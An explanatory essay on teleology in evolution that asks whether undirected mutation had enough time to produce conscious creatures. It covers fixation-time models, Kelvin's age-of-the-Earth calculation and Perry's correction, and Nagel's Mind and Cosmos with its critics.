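# Teleology in evolution and the time needed for conscious creatures to appear

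## Consciousness, natural selection and the time available

Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes. In discussions of evolution, it usually means the idea that the history of life has tended towards certain outcomes, such as complex organisms or conscious minds, rather than just happening to arrive at them. Most biologists see no such tendency. They hold that new hereditary variants arise regardless of whether they are useful, and that those that help organisms reproduce become more common.

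The American philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked this account in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). Among other things, he doubted that chance mutations could have supplied what complex life required in the time since life began. The book's reviewer in the London Review of Books thought this was its weakest part, because Nagel presented a problem of probability without giving any figures, so readers could not tell whether, for example, another two billion years would have been enough.

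The first question is whether undirected evolution needs more time than it had. If it does, the second is whether teleology would shorten the wait. A shortage of time would not prove teleology, because the estimate might have left out some ordinary source of variation, or life on Earth might have been lucky.

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for example if it feels pain rather than merely pulling away from damage. This definition does not require language, self-awareness or much intelligence.

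Organisms pass on their traits mostly through DNA, a long molecule whose sequence is written in four chemical letters. A mutation is a change in that sequence, often a copying error in one letter. Biologists call mutation undirected when a change is not more likely to occur because it would be useful, though changes may be more likely at some places in the sequence than at others. Natural selection is the spread of variants that make their carriers leave more offspring. Genetic drift is the rise and fall of variants through luck, because some individuals happen to breed and others don't. A variant reaches fixation when every member of a population carries it. The neo-Darwinian account is the view that evolution works by undirected mutation, with selection and drift determining which variants spread.

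Whether selection or drift determines a variant's fate depends on population size. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter, puts the boundary at a fitness difference of about 1/Nₑ. The effective population size, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with as much drift as the real one. If Nₑ is 10,000, selection can hardly act on an advantage much smaller than one part in ten thousand.

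### Three meanings of teleology

Biologists often say that the heart is for pumping blood, without meaning anything mystical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces one standard reading of such statements to the philosopher Larry Wright. On this reading, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Later philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, tied the "because" to natural selection. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood and their owners left descendants. Noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't why people have noses, so it isn't a function of noses. Purpose in this sense is a product of past selection, so it cannot make selection any faster.

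Nagel's teleology does not rely on a designer's intentions, but some earlier accounts do. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the universe and its living things based on an eternal model. William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that organisms are structured as they are because a benevolent creator designed them for certain purposes. Such a designer could shorten the time needed for conscious creatures to appear by any amount.

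Nagel proposes natural teleology, the view that nature tends towards certain outcomes by its own laws, with no mind intending them. The idea descends from Aristotle, who explained the growth of an individual organism by a goal inside the organism itself. Nagel extends it to the whole history of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the complaints against teleological notions that the biologist Ernst Mayr collected in 1988: that they bring in a special life-force, make the future cause the present, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and ascribe the action of a mind where there is none. The last complaint does not apply to natural teleology, which by definition involves no such mind. Nagel still has to answer the complaint about the future, because it seems strange that a goal life has not yet reached could influence which mutations occur now.

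### The dates

The geological time scale and molecular clocks help establish how much time evolution had. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (2026), which keeps the official time scale, starts it at the age of the oldest solids in the Solar System, which are grains preserved in meteorites. Biologists use molecular clocks to date the branching of living groups. They count the genetic differences between living species and use fossils of known age to convert the count into years. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* applies this method to eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which include all animals and plants.

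Two recent molecular clock studies give different dates for the origin of animals. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* places it shortly before the first animal fossils. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, place it roughly 90 to 200 million years earlier. The difference depends largely on how missing fossils are interpreted. A clock needs a date before which a group did not exist, and some researchers have taken one from the Weng'an rocks of China, which are about 590 million years old and preserve soft microscopic organisms very well but contain no definite animals. Lole Durbin and colleagues examined similar rocks in Mongolia from a time when animals certainly existed, and found no definite animals there either. This badly weakens the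 inference from Weng'an, and the older dates now seem more likely.

The origin of nervous systems is even harder to date, because they rarely fossilise. Jellyfish and insects have nervous systems and sponges do not, so the table uses the common ancestor of the Eumetazoa (roughly, all animals except sponges) as an approximate stand-in for the first animal with a nervous system.

| Event | Million years ago | Basis |
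|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Earth | 4,567 | International Commission on Stratigraphy |
| First life | perhaps 3,500 | round figure in the London Review of Books |
| Last common ancestor of eukaryotes | 1,800–1,670 | *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* |
| First animals | 800–700 | Lole Durbin and colleagues |
| | 613–593 | *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* |
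| Ancestor of the Eumetazoa (nervous systems) | 745–709 | Lole Durbin and colleagues, central estimates |
| | 591–578 | *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* |
| Start of the Cambrian period | 538.8 | International Commission on Stratigraphy |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 0.3 | oldest known fossils |

The disagreement over when animals with nervous systems appeared is small compared with the nearly three billion years between first life and the first nervous systems. It matters much more for the time between those animals and the Cambrian, the period in which most of the major animal groups show up as fossils. That time was 170 to 206 million years on the older dates and 39 to 52 million on the younger ones.

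The table has no row for the first conscious animal because the date is disputed. Experience leaves no fossils, and theories differ about which abilities or kinds of brain go with it. If consciousness appeared later, undirected evolution had more time to produce it.

### How fast a useful variant spreads

Slight advantages can add up to large changes, though in the decades after Darwin it was common to say they never could. H. T. J. Norton of Trinity College, Cambridge, was the first to check this with a table of numbers, which Reginald Punnett printed in *Mimicry in Butterflies* (1915). The reviewer in the London Review of Books calls Norton's results the first of many models to show how much a slight advantage can do. With an advantage of 1 per cent, 100 members of a new variety survive to breed for every 99 of the old kind. If the new variety starts as 2 per cent of the population and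 the variant is dominant, meaning that one copy of it has the full effect, the new variety makes up between 89 and 97 per cent after 1,000 generations.

Norton's table also covers recessive variants, which spread more slowly. A recessive variant has an effect only in individuals with two copies, and while it is rare, almost every copy is in an individual that has only one and so gains no benefit. At the same 1 per cent advantage, Norton gives 189,092 generations for the first stage alone, from extremely rare to merely rare.

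Norton left out luck, and a new mutation needs a lot of it. It begins as one copy in one individual, and that individual may leave no young. J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927. As the University of British Columbia's *Probabilistic Model* sets out, he assumed a population of constant size in which the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events. Carriers of the new variant have on average 1 + s offspring where others have 1; s is the selective advantage. Let P be the probability that the variant's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the first carrier's offspring do, which gives

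1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P).

For small s and P, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1+s)P + P²/2. Cancelling leaves sP ≈ P²/2, so P ≈ 2s.

A variant with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, so most such mutations are lost even though they are useful. This is still far better than the odds for a neutral variant, which makes no difference to reproduction. In a population of N animals, each with two copies of every gene, a new neutral variant has a chance of 1/(2N), which is 1 in 20,000 for 10,000 animals.

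The time to fixation follows from a similar piece of arithmetic. Each generation the ratio of new copies to old ones grows by a factor of about 1 + s. It has to climb from 1 : 2N to roughly 2N : 1, a total factor of (2N)², and that takes about

(2/s) × ln(2N) generations,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For s = 0.01 and N = 10,000 the formula gives 200 × 9.9, or about 2,000 generations. An insect that breeds once a year would need 2,000 years. At the 25 to 30 years that de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, allow for a human generation, it comes to 50,000 or 60,000 years. A neutral variant that gets there by drift needs about 4N generations, here 40,000.

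Both formulas are approximations. Simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, with 250,000 individuals and 200,000 runs for each value of s, closely match 2s for small advantages but fall below it for large ones. Chance matters more when a few parents produce most of the young, and *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general version as 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. The figure of 2,000 generations is an average. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* reports that the time can vary a lot by chance even in very large populations, and that dominance makes surprisingly little difference, which seems to conflict with Norton's slow column. Dominance probably makes little difference because the few recessive variants that succeed are those that drift has already carried past the slow stage.

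About 290,000 successive sweeps of 2,000 generations each would fit into the time since the youngest date for the Eumetazoa, in an animal that breeds once a year. Sweeps can also overlap. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* describes laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* over 60,000 generations, in which many mutations were usually becoming more common at once. These mutations also interfered with each other, since a beneficial mutation can lose out to a rival line with a better one. In large populations, this interference makes evolution much slower than the simple formulas suggest.

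### What an estimate of time needs

A successful mutation spreads quickly, but the formulas only measure the time after it has appeared, and a doubter like Nagel is asking about the time before that. Punnett saw this gap. Although he printed Norton's table, he thought selection had only spread an existing likeness between mimic and model, not built it up from small variations.

Any estimate of the whole time has to fix a starting point, a target and a supply of variation, and changing any of them can affect the estimate more than everything discussed in the last few paragraphs. The starting point affects the chance that a useful variant is lost. A single new copy with a 1 per cent advantage is lost 98 times in 100. If 200 of 10,000 animals already carry one copy each, as in Norton's example, the chance of losing every copy is only about 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2 per cent.

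The pace of evolution also depends on the supply of mutations. Suppose an adaptation requires one particular change to a single DNA letter, and each copy of the gene has a one in a hundred million chance of acquiring it per generation. A population of 10,000 animals has 20,000 copies, so the change appears about once in 5,000 generations. Only one in fifty of these mutations goes on to spread through the population, so the average wait for a successful one is 250,000 generations, more than a hundred times as long as it then takes to spread. In a population of a million, the wait falls to 2,500 generations, while the time to spread rises only from about 2,000 generations to 2,900.

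The estimated wait depends just as much on whether we count only one outcome named in advance or every outcome that would do the same job. If any of a thousand different changes would have served equally well, the wait in the small population drops from 250,000 generations to 250.

Linguistics has had a smaller version of this dispute. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argued that the human capacity for language must rest on a single mutation, because it arose within about 100,000 years, which was too little time for more than one to appear and reach fixation. De Boer and colleagues accepted their assumptions and calculated the probabilities for an effective population of at most 15,000 people. They found that a single mutation with a huge advantage is much more likely to reach fixation if it occurs, but it is so unlikely to occur that a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects, several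 of them spreading at the same time, is more probable.

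## Kelvin's young Earth and the first argument from lack of time

Evolution first seemed to have too little time in the 1860s, when the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was about 100 million years old. Charles Darwin had assumed it was much older. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he illustrated the length of geological time by estimating how long the sea had taken to wear away the great chalk-topped dome of rock that once covered the Weald, between the North and South Downs in south-east England.

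Darwin Online's side-by-side editions of the *Origin* give the figures Darwin used. The two lines of hills are 22 miles apart, and the missing rock was on average 1,100 feet thick. Darwin assumed that the sea wears back a 500-foot cliff by one inch a century. Twenty-two miles is 1,393,920 inches, so the cliff would take 139,392,000 years to retreat that distance. The rock was 2.2 times as thick as the cliff was high, which brings the total to 306,662,400 years. The rate of one inch a century was a guess, so the total is less precise than its nine digits suggest.

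Darwin soon lost faith in the calculation. In the second edition, as Darwin Online shows, he added that two or three inches a century might be safer, which cut the total to 150 or 100 million years. In a list of corrections enclosed with his letter to Charles Lyell of 20 November 1860, he wrote "The confounded Wealden calculation, to be struck out", and credited a hostile review and the geologist John Phillips with convincing him. The passage is missing from the third edition of 1861, so he dropped the figure before the physicists had published anything against it. He was right to drop it, because the chalk stopped forming about 66 million years ago and could hardly have eroded before that, which makes his original figure more than four times too long.

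The historian Frank James writes that Darwin needed such a long period for natural selection to work. Darwin certainly wanted a long period, but his Weald calculation was about erosion and gave no estimate of how long evolution takes.

### Thomson's calculation

William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin in 1892, tried to estimate when the Earth's surface became solid in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862). He thought many geologists were ignoring thermodynamics. Mines get warmer with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the ground. Unless something replaces that heat, the Earth is cooling, and it cannot have been cooling forever.

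Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a ball of solid rock at its melting point, about 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than the present surface. He also assumed that the surface cooled at once and stayed cool. This has some basis, since lava that has crusted over is cool enough to walk on within weeks. From then on, heat left the interior only by conduction through rock that did not move.

In such a ball, a cold skin thickens inwards, more and more slowly. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter compare it to a hot turkey in a freezer in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007). The outermost centimetre of meat cools in about 5 minutes, but the outermost two centimetres need 20. As the skin thickens, the same difference in temperature stretches over a greater depth, so the temperature just below the surface climbs less steeply. The steepness therefore gives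 the time since cooling began. Thomson's formula for it is

g = V / (35.4 √t),

where g is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, V is the initial excess temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and t is the time in years. The 35.4 comes from measurements of how well rocks near Edinburgh conduct heat. Solving for the time gives

t = (V / 35.4g)².

Observers had found that the temperature rises by about one degree for every 50 feet of depth. With a melting point of V = 7,000 degrees and a gradient of g = 1/50 degree per foot, the bracket comes to about 9,890, and its square is 98 million years. A melting point of 10,000 degrees, which Thomson called "extremely high", would give 200 million years.

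The calculated age varies inversely with the square of the temperature gradient, so doubling the gradient cuts the age to a quarter. Reported gradients ranged from one degree in 110 feet to one in 15, and nobody knew how well very hot rock conducts heat. Thomson therefore allowed a range of 20 million to 400 million years.

Kelvin also put a limit on the Sun's age. The only source he knew for its heat was the energy released as its matter fell together, which could have kept it shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The agreement between this limit and his estimate for the Earth probably made him more confident in both. In an 1897 address he narrowed the Earth's age to between 20 and 40 million years, and thought the lower figure more likely. By then many geologists had accepted something like his earlier estimate. Geikie (1902) estimated from the rocks that life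 began probably not much less than 100 million years ago.

### Mivart, Gray and directed variation

The English zoologist St George Mivart accepted evolution but did not believe natural selection was its main cause. In *On the Genesis of Species* (1871), he took Thomson's figure of 100 million years and asked whether it was anywhere near enough time for selection acting on small chance variations. To answer, he estimated in two ways how much time selection requires.

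Mivart based one estimate on the levels of animal classification. He allowed 1,000 years for the proboscis monkey to become a distinct species, ten times as long for the differences between genera (groups of related species), ten times as long again for those between families, and so on. He found it hard to believe that all animal evolution could have taken less than 2,000 million years. He based another estimate on fossils. Sharks, trilobites and relatives of the cuttlefish already existed in the Upper Silurian, which he dated to about 25 million years ago. Because animals seemed to have changed so little since then, he supposed that the evolution before it had taken at least a hundred times as long, or 2,500 million years, which is 25 times what Thomson allowed.

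Both results depend on multipliers that Mivart simply chose, though nobody in 1871 had better estimates. He also quoted a writer named Murphy, who guessed that breeding a greyhound from a wolf-like ancestor took 500 years and that an elephant should take "much more than a million times as long" to evolve from a single-celled creature.

Mivart thought the difficulty would disappear if new forms arose "with comparative suddenness", under laws partly internal to the organism, much as a crystal's shape depends on the substance it is made of. He borrowed Francis Galton's image of a ball with many flat faces, which rests on one face until something pushes it hard enough to roll it onto the next. In this analogy, the environment provides the push, but the organism's own nature determines which forms it can settle into.

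If evolution worked like this, it would take less time because large jumps would skip the intermediate steps. Mivart never said how often the jumps happen, so his theory would have fitted an Earth of almost any age. His teleology also involved minds and intentions. He thought one motive behind the evolution of the horse might have been that humans would later use it.

Asa Gray, an American botanist and one of Darwin's strongest supporters, had proposed directed variation in 1860, two years before Thomson's paper. Lack of time was not his reason, and he even defended Darwin against a reviewer who complained of the endless ages in the *Origin*. Gray argued that selection can only preserve or destroy variations, and that nobody knew what produced them. Until somebody did, he advised Darwin to assume "that variation has been led along certain beneficial lines". Gray believed that God led it.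 He compared variation to streams on a sloping plain, which cut their own channels as gravity pulls them down but may still run where someone planned.

Darwin answered him in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868) by imagining a builder who makes a house from stones that have fallen off a cliff, choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches and flat ones for the roof. Natural laws gave each stone its shape, but not for the sake of the house. The analogy shows that selection could use variations that nobody had directed toward a purpose, though it doesn't prove that God played no part in variation.

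Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, responded to the shortage of time differently from Mivart. He was inclined to accept Thomson's limit and put the start of the Cambrian only 24 million years ago, but he kept natural selection and argued that it normally worked faster than recent species suggested. They had changed slowly, he argued, because the climate of the last 60,000 years had been unusually steady.

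### Darwin's replies

Darwin told Wallace in April 1869 that Thomson's views had been "for some time one of my sorest troubles". In that year's edition of the *Origin* he reported the geologist James Croll's estimate of 60 million years since the first Cambrian rocks, and admitted that this seemed very short for so much change. He added that many elements of the calculation were "more or less doubtful" and that Thomson allowed a wide margin (Darwin Online).

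Darwin did not attack Thomson's figure directly. The Darwin Correspondence Project quotes him telling his ally Thomas Henry Huxley that he might have been "less deferential" if he had read Huxley's criticisms first. In a bolder letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker, he said he felt convinced that the world would turn out to be older than Thomson's defenders claimed.

In the last edition of *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1872, Darwin called the objection "probably one of the gravest as yet advanced". He replied that nobody knew how fast species change, measured in years, and that many thinkers doubted whether anyone knew enough about the Earth's interior to work out its age. He also suggested that if the young Earth was more violent than the present one, as Thomson held, living conditions would have changed faster and made species change faster too. These replies didn't give a rate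 of evolution, but the doubt about the Earth's interior proved well founded.

### Where the calculation went wrong

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published in *Nature* the following year. He wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he looked at the assumptions.

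Kelvin had assumed that heat moves no more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface. Perry considered an interior that could flow, where hot material would rise and cooler material would sink, continually bringing fresh heat to the base of the crust. The cold outer layer would stop thickening, and the temperature gradient near the surface could stay steep for a very long time. Perry found that with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly mixed interior, the measured gradients would fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

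A rough sum with Kelvin's own inputs shows why the difference is so large. If the interior is well mixed, the gradient in the lid is just the temperature difference across it divided by its thickness, L. For each square metre of its surface, a ball of radius R holds as much heat as a layer of rock R/3 thick. All of that heat has to escape through the lid, so the time taken for the gradient to fall from g₀ to g is

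t = (RL / 3κ) × ln(g₀/g),

where κ, the thermal diffusivity, measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. On Kelvin's figures it is about 37 square metres a year, which makes the first factor about 2.9 billion years. The gradient starts at 78 degrees Celsius per kilometre and has to fall to about 36, so the Earth would be roughly 2.2 billion years old. In Kelvin's version only the outer hundred kilometres or so have lost much heat after 100 million years. In Perry's, the whole planet has been cooling.

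In a reply printed in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin said there was no reason to think that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. Perry had suggested that too, but his argument for a flowing interior didn't depend on it. Kelvin also rejected the flow, because studies of the Earth's tides had convinced him that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres were as rigid as steel. Perry thought that rock could be rigid from one tide to the next and still creep over a billion years. Geologists now agree with him, and computer models of the flow have confirmed his reasoning.

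Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, but adding it to his calculation hardly changes the answer, as American Scientist explains. Ernest Rutherford helped to spread the usual story that this ignorance caused Kelvin's error, with an anecdote about a lecture he gave in 1904 with Kelvin in the audience. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat now leaving the planet, but this heat arises throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres deep. If the rock stays still, only the heat from the outer hundred kilometres, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume, can affect the temperature gradient at the surface within 100 million years. Even with modern values for the gradient, the initial temperature and the properties of the rock, Kelvin's method gives only 24 to 96 million years.

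Perry's argument removed the limit Kelvin had drawn from the Earth's heat, but not the one he had drawn from the Sun. In the Sun's case, Kelvin was in fact missing a source of energy. The Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium, which no physicist of the 1890s could have known.

Radioactivity did settle the age of the Earth, by providing a way to date rocks. A radioactive element decays at a known rate, so a mineral's age can be calculated from the proportion of the element that has turned into its end product. By 1907 the American chemist Bertram Boltwood had calculated ages of up to about 2 billion years for some minerals, and in 1956 the geochemist Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to date the Earth at 4.55 billion years.

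### After the correction

Thomson's argument was easy to check because he had stated everything that went into it. The shortage of time disappeared once the estimate of the Earth's age changed. Mivart wanted 25 times as much time as Thomson allowed, and the Earth turned out to be about 45 times as old as Thomson had estimated.

However, Mivart wanted his 2,500 million years for animals alone, and animals have existed for 800 million at most, so his own figure would still leave a shortage. But he based that figure on a guess that the time from the first animals to the end of the Silurian was a hundred times longer than the time since. It was actually shorter, because the Silurian ended about 420 million years ago and the first animals lived between 170 and 380 million years before that. A follower of Mivart could answer that something must have sped up evolution. To show that, they would need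 to know how fast selection can go unaided, which is a question for genetics, a field that hardly existed in 1871.

Later doubters, including Nagel, know how old the Earth is, but they question whether there were enough useful mutations. Other things being equal, 45 times as many years give only 45 times as many mutations. That is enough if useful mutations are 25 times too rare, but it makes no real difference if they are a trillion times too rare. We can't tell from the Earth's age which is closer to the truth.

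## Nagel's argument that chance and selection are not enough

Nagel (2012) spends only a few pages of *Mind and Cosmos* on the supply of mutations. Most of the book is about the mind, with a chapter each on consciousness, reasoning and value. Nagel became known in this field for the essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which argued that we could know all the physical facts about a bat's brain and still not know how it feels to be a bat.

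In the book, Nagel argues against reductive materialism, the view that the laws of physics can in principle explain everything, including life and minds. He accepts that life evolved over billions of years and that natural selection played a part, but he doubts that it was the only process at work. He gives two arguments, which he often doesn't separate. The argument from probability is that chance may not have produced enough usable mutations in the time available. The argument from explanation is that even a complete physical history of life would not explain why some living things are conscious.

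### The supply of mutations

Nagel makes the argument from probability on pages 5 to 11. He writes that the more he learns about the chemistry of life, the harder he finds the standard account to believe, though he calls this "just the opinion of a layman" who reads popular science. On page 6 he defends "the untutored reaction of incredulity" and asks two questions. The first is how likely it was that physics and chemistry alone would produce self-reproducing life on the early Earth. The second is how likely it was that, once life existed, physical accident would cause enough viable mutations "in the available geological time" for selection to produce the organisms we see.

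Selection can only choose among variants that already exist, so it is fair to ask where viable mutations, those whose carriers can live and breed, came from. Nagel complains on page 9 that the biologist Richard Dawkins imagines the eye evolving through a series of slightly different bodies, as if the necessary changes in DNA were no problem. Nagel calls it "an open question" whether evolution needed, besides chance, "some other factors determining and restricting the forms of genetic variation".

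Those other factors need not be teleological. In a footnote Nagel cites the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, who think that organisms vary in ways that make evolution easier and see no need to revise physics because of it. If they are right, useful variants are more common than they seem, and no new law of nature is needed to produce them. Nagel answers on page 48 that a materialist would still have to explain this bias by physical principles. That demand is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think it can't be met.

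Nagel finds the origin of life an even harder problem, because natural selection cannot begin until something reproduces. He is troubled most by the genetic code, which cells use to translate DNA sequences into proteins, because the pairing between those sequences and the amino acids that make up proteins looks arbitrary. In *Awaiting a New Darwin*, the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr (2013) admits that nobody knows exactly how the first replicating system arose, but thinks that a discovery in the 1980s removed the main obstacle. DNA can't copy itself without proteins, and cells can't make those proteins without DNA, so it was hard to see how either could have come first. Chemists then found that some molecules of RNA, a close relative of DNA, can speed up chemical reactions as proteins do. RNA can also carry hereditary information, so it may have come before both.

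Nagel addresses this idea in a footnote on page 49, where he says that the same questions of probability apply to RNA. Orr agrees that the first RNA molecules probably required some luck. But even if the origin of life was very unlikely, it doesn't follow that evolution was short of mutations afterwards.

Some of Nagel's doubts come from the intelligent design movement, whose members argue that certain features of life require a designer. On page 10 he recommends the criticisms of Michael Behe and Stephen Meyer, and of David Berlinski, who raises similar problems without concluding that there was a designer. Nagel doesn't believe in one either, but on page 12 he calls this an "ungrounded assumption", since he lacks the sense of the divine that other people report. He thinks the movement's critics have shown how to resist its conclusion but have not answered its doubts. He refers readers to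 the books on both sides for the grounds of this verdict. Scialabba (2016), in *Mindfulness*, complains that Nagel never explains in any detail the reasoning behind his judgements on evolution.

### Replies about the shortage

The most damaging reply still comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who complains in the London Review of Books that Nagel gives no figures. He adds that intuitions are "worth nothing" in this area. Biologists have models like Norton's, and others that estimate how long a series of small changes would take to build a complex organ such as the eye. Nagel discusses neither kind.

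In *Do You Only Have a Brain?* (The Nation, 2012), Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg object that the common sense Nagel relies on also suggests that the Earth is flat and that the Sun goes round it. Nagel's claim is a little more careful than they allow, since he says on page 7 that the evidence is too indirect to oblige anyone to give up their common-sense disbelief. Orr replies that any historical science, including whatever Nagel would replace the present theory with, has to work with indirect evidence, and that biologists have also observed evolution in experiments.

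Common sense is a poor guide here because nobody has experience with such large numbers. The single-letter change in the earlier example has odds of one in a hundred million per gene copy, but in a population of a million animals it occurs about once every 50 generations, or 20,000 times in a million generations. Other steps might be as improbable as they sound, and the only way to find out is to calculate their odds.

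Nagel also wonders how a viable mutation could always have been available, from the first cell to the present. Orr replies that one wasn't always available, and that species that didn't get one in time died out, as most species have. Everyone alive descends from an unbroken line of survivors, and that would be true whether useful mutations were common or rare. This removes one reason to suspect that useful mutations were too rare, but it doesn't show that they were common.

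Another problem is that Nagel asks for the probability of a specified target, meaning one particular outcome named in advance. On page 6 he asks about the chance of mutations sufficient to produce "the organisms that actually exist", and on page 48 he again asks about the history that actually occurred. Any history that involves chance will look almost impossible if we describe it in enough detail. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so whatever order a good shuffle produces was extremely unlikely beforehand.

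Nagel anticipates this reply on page 49, where he says it is not enough to answer, "Something had to happen, so why not this?" He would be right if the pack came out sorted by suit, because very few of the possible orders are sorted. But to argue the same way about life, he would need some idea of how many of the possible histories lead to complex or conscious creatures, and he has none.

### How likely a result has to be

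Nagel is inconsistent about how probable evolution must make its results. On page 6 he asks for a "nonnegligible probability", on page 48 the necessary mutations have to be "not unlikely", and on page 53 consciousness must be "something to be expected". These standards are very different, since a chance of one in a hundred is not negligible, but nobody would expect the result. His general rule, on page 47, is the demanding one that to explain an event, we must show why an event of that type was likely.

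The philosopher Elliott Sober, who had read the manuscript for the publisher, rejects this rule in *Remarkable Facts* (2012). Suppose a couple have two daughters. Each child had a one in two chance of being a girl, so the chance of two girls was one in four. The facts about eggs and sperm explain how the couple came to have two girls, even though another combination was more likely.

Leiter and Weisberg give the example of Down syndrome, which affects about 1 per cent of children born to women over 40. They say that this fact adequately explains why a particular child has the condition, although nobody could have predicted it. The percentage alone seems to explain little, since the main explanation is the extra chromosome.

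David Yates (2013), in a review also titled *Mind and Cosmos*, gives a better example. A man's heavy smoking can explain his death from lung cancer, even though most heavy smokers don't die of it.

Sober also shows how quickly Nagel's demand becomes unreasonable. If the universe had to pass through 200 stages to reach consciousness, and each stage had a 99 per cent chance of leading to the next, the chance of completing all 199 steps would be 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 13.5 per cent. Consciousness would be unlikely even though each step was very likely. For consciousness to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance above 99.65 per cent.

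Sober's chain allows only one try at each step. If a failed step gets a second independent try, both tries fail only once in 10,000 times, and the whole chain succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. Extra time can therefore make an unlikely result likely, provided that the first failure doesn't end the process.

The answer also depends on whether we ask about the Earth or the universe. Suppose that each suitable planet has a one in a million chance of producing conscious creatures, and that there are ten million such planets. Consciousness would be very unlikely on any particular planet, but the chance of its appearing on at least one would be above 99.99 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers. Sober argues that Nagel can't infer a fault in biology from the improbability of consciousness appearing on Earth.

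Nagel accepts that some things are flukes, but not remarkable facts. He writes that "systematic features of the natural world are not coincidences" (p. 47). Thomas (2018), in *Intelligibility All the Way Down*, traces this to Nagel's rationalism, his belief that the world makes sense at every level, so that an unexplained fact is always a reason to look for a deeper explanation. Nagel thinks that scientists share this belief. Yates replies that they can't share it in the form Nagel needs. If the laws of physics involve chance, today's pleasant weather may have been improbable, and meteorology is still a science. Consciousness is more remarkable than the weather, but Yates suspects that this is due as much to us as to consciousness. Sober finds Beethoven remarkable but is content to regard his existence as a fluke.

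### Explaining consciousness "as such"

The argument from explanation starts from the claim that experience is not purely physical. On pages 40 and 41 Nagel compares the brain with water. The properties of H₂O fully account for water's density, liquidity and other features. But we can apparently imagine the brain state that goes with tasting sugar occurring without any taste. Nagel concludes that the taste is more than the brain state. Many philosophers of mind disagree, and on page 43 he invites them to treat the rest of his argument as hypothetical.

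He then distinguishes a constitutive explanation, of what makes a physical system conscious, from a historical explanation, of how conscious systems came to exist over time. Nagel thinks something would remain unexplained even if we had a theory from which we could tell exactly which brains are conscious and a complete physical account of how those brains evolved. He uses two examples on pages 47 to 52 to show why.

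If four members of a family die within a short time from unrelated causes, those causes explain why each person died, but not why four members of one family died. That is a coincidence. If all four had died of the same rare hereditary disease, it would not be a coincidence, because each fell ill partly because they belonged to that family.

The other example is a pocket calculator. Someone presses 3, +, 5 and =, and an 8 appears. The electronics explain why that shape lit up on the screen, but to explain why the answer is right, we have to add that somebody designed the circuits to do arithmetic.

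In both examples, A explains B, and B entails C. Nagel holds (p. 52) that A explains C only if there is some internal connection between these two steps: "There must be something about A itself that makes C a likely consequence."

| Case | A | B | C | What would connect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Four separate causes of death | Four people die | Four members of one family die | A hereditary disease or a vendetta |
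| Calculator | Events in the circuits | An 8 appears | The answer is right | A design for doing arithmetic |
| Consciousness | The physical history of evolution | Animals with certain brains appear | Conscious animals appear | A theory that nobody has yet |

Even unlimited time or more mutations would not answer this argument. If the Earth had lasted so long that the right kind of brain was certain to evolve, consciousness would also have been certain, but Nagel would still call it unexplained. He allows on page 45 that physical evolution may be both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and on page 60 he calls consciousness produced as a side effect of that evolution "inevitable, perhaps, but inexplicable as such".

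This is a problem for his own rule, because with unlimited time A does make C likely. Yates avoids the problem by separating two things that Nagel means by "intelligible". A theory can make an event intelligible by making it more probable than not, or by showing that it is no coincidence, and it can do either without the other. Given enough families, one of them will almost certainly suffer four unrelated deaths, but those deaths are still a coincidence. Lung cancer in a smoker is an example of an improbable event that is not a coincidence. On this reading, Nagel's complaint is that the laws that produced our brains have nothing to do with the principles that make those brains conscious. Yates thinks this is the more interesting argument and regrets that Nagel tied it to claims about probability.

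Even so, the examples may not apply to consciousness. Four unrelated deaths are suspicious because each could easily have happened without the others. But if a constitutive theory is true, the right kind of brain can't occur without consciousness. Evolution producing such a brain would be a coincidence only if very few kinds of brain were conscious and nothing favoured them. Whether both conditions hold is again partly a question of probability.

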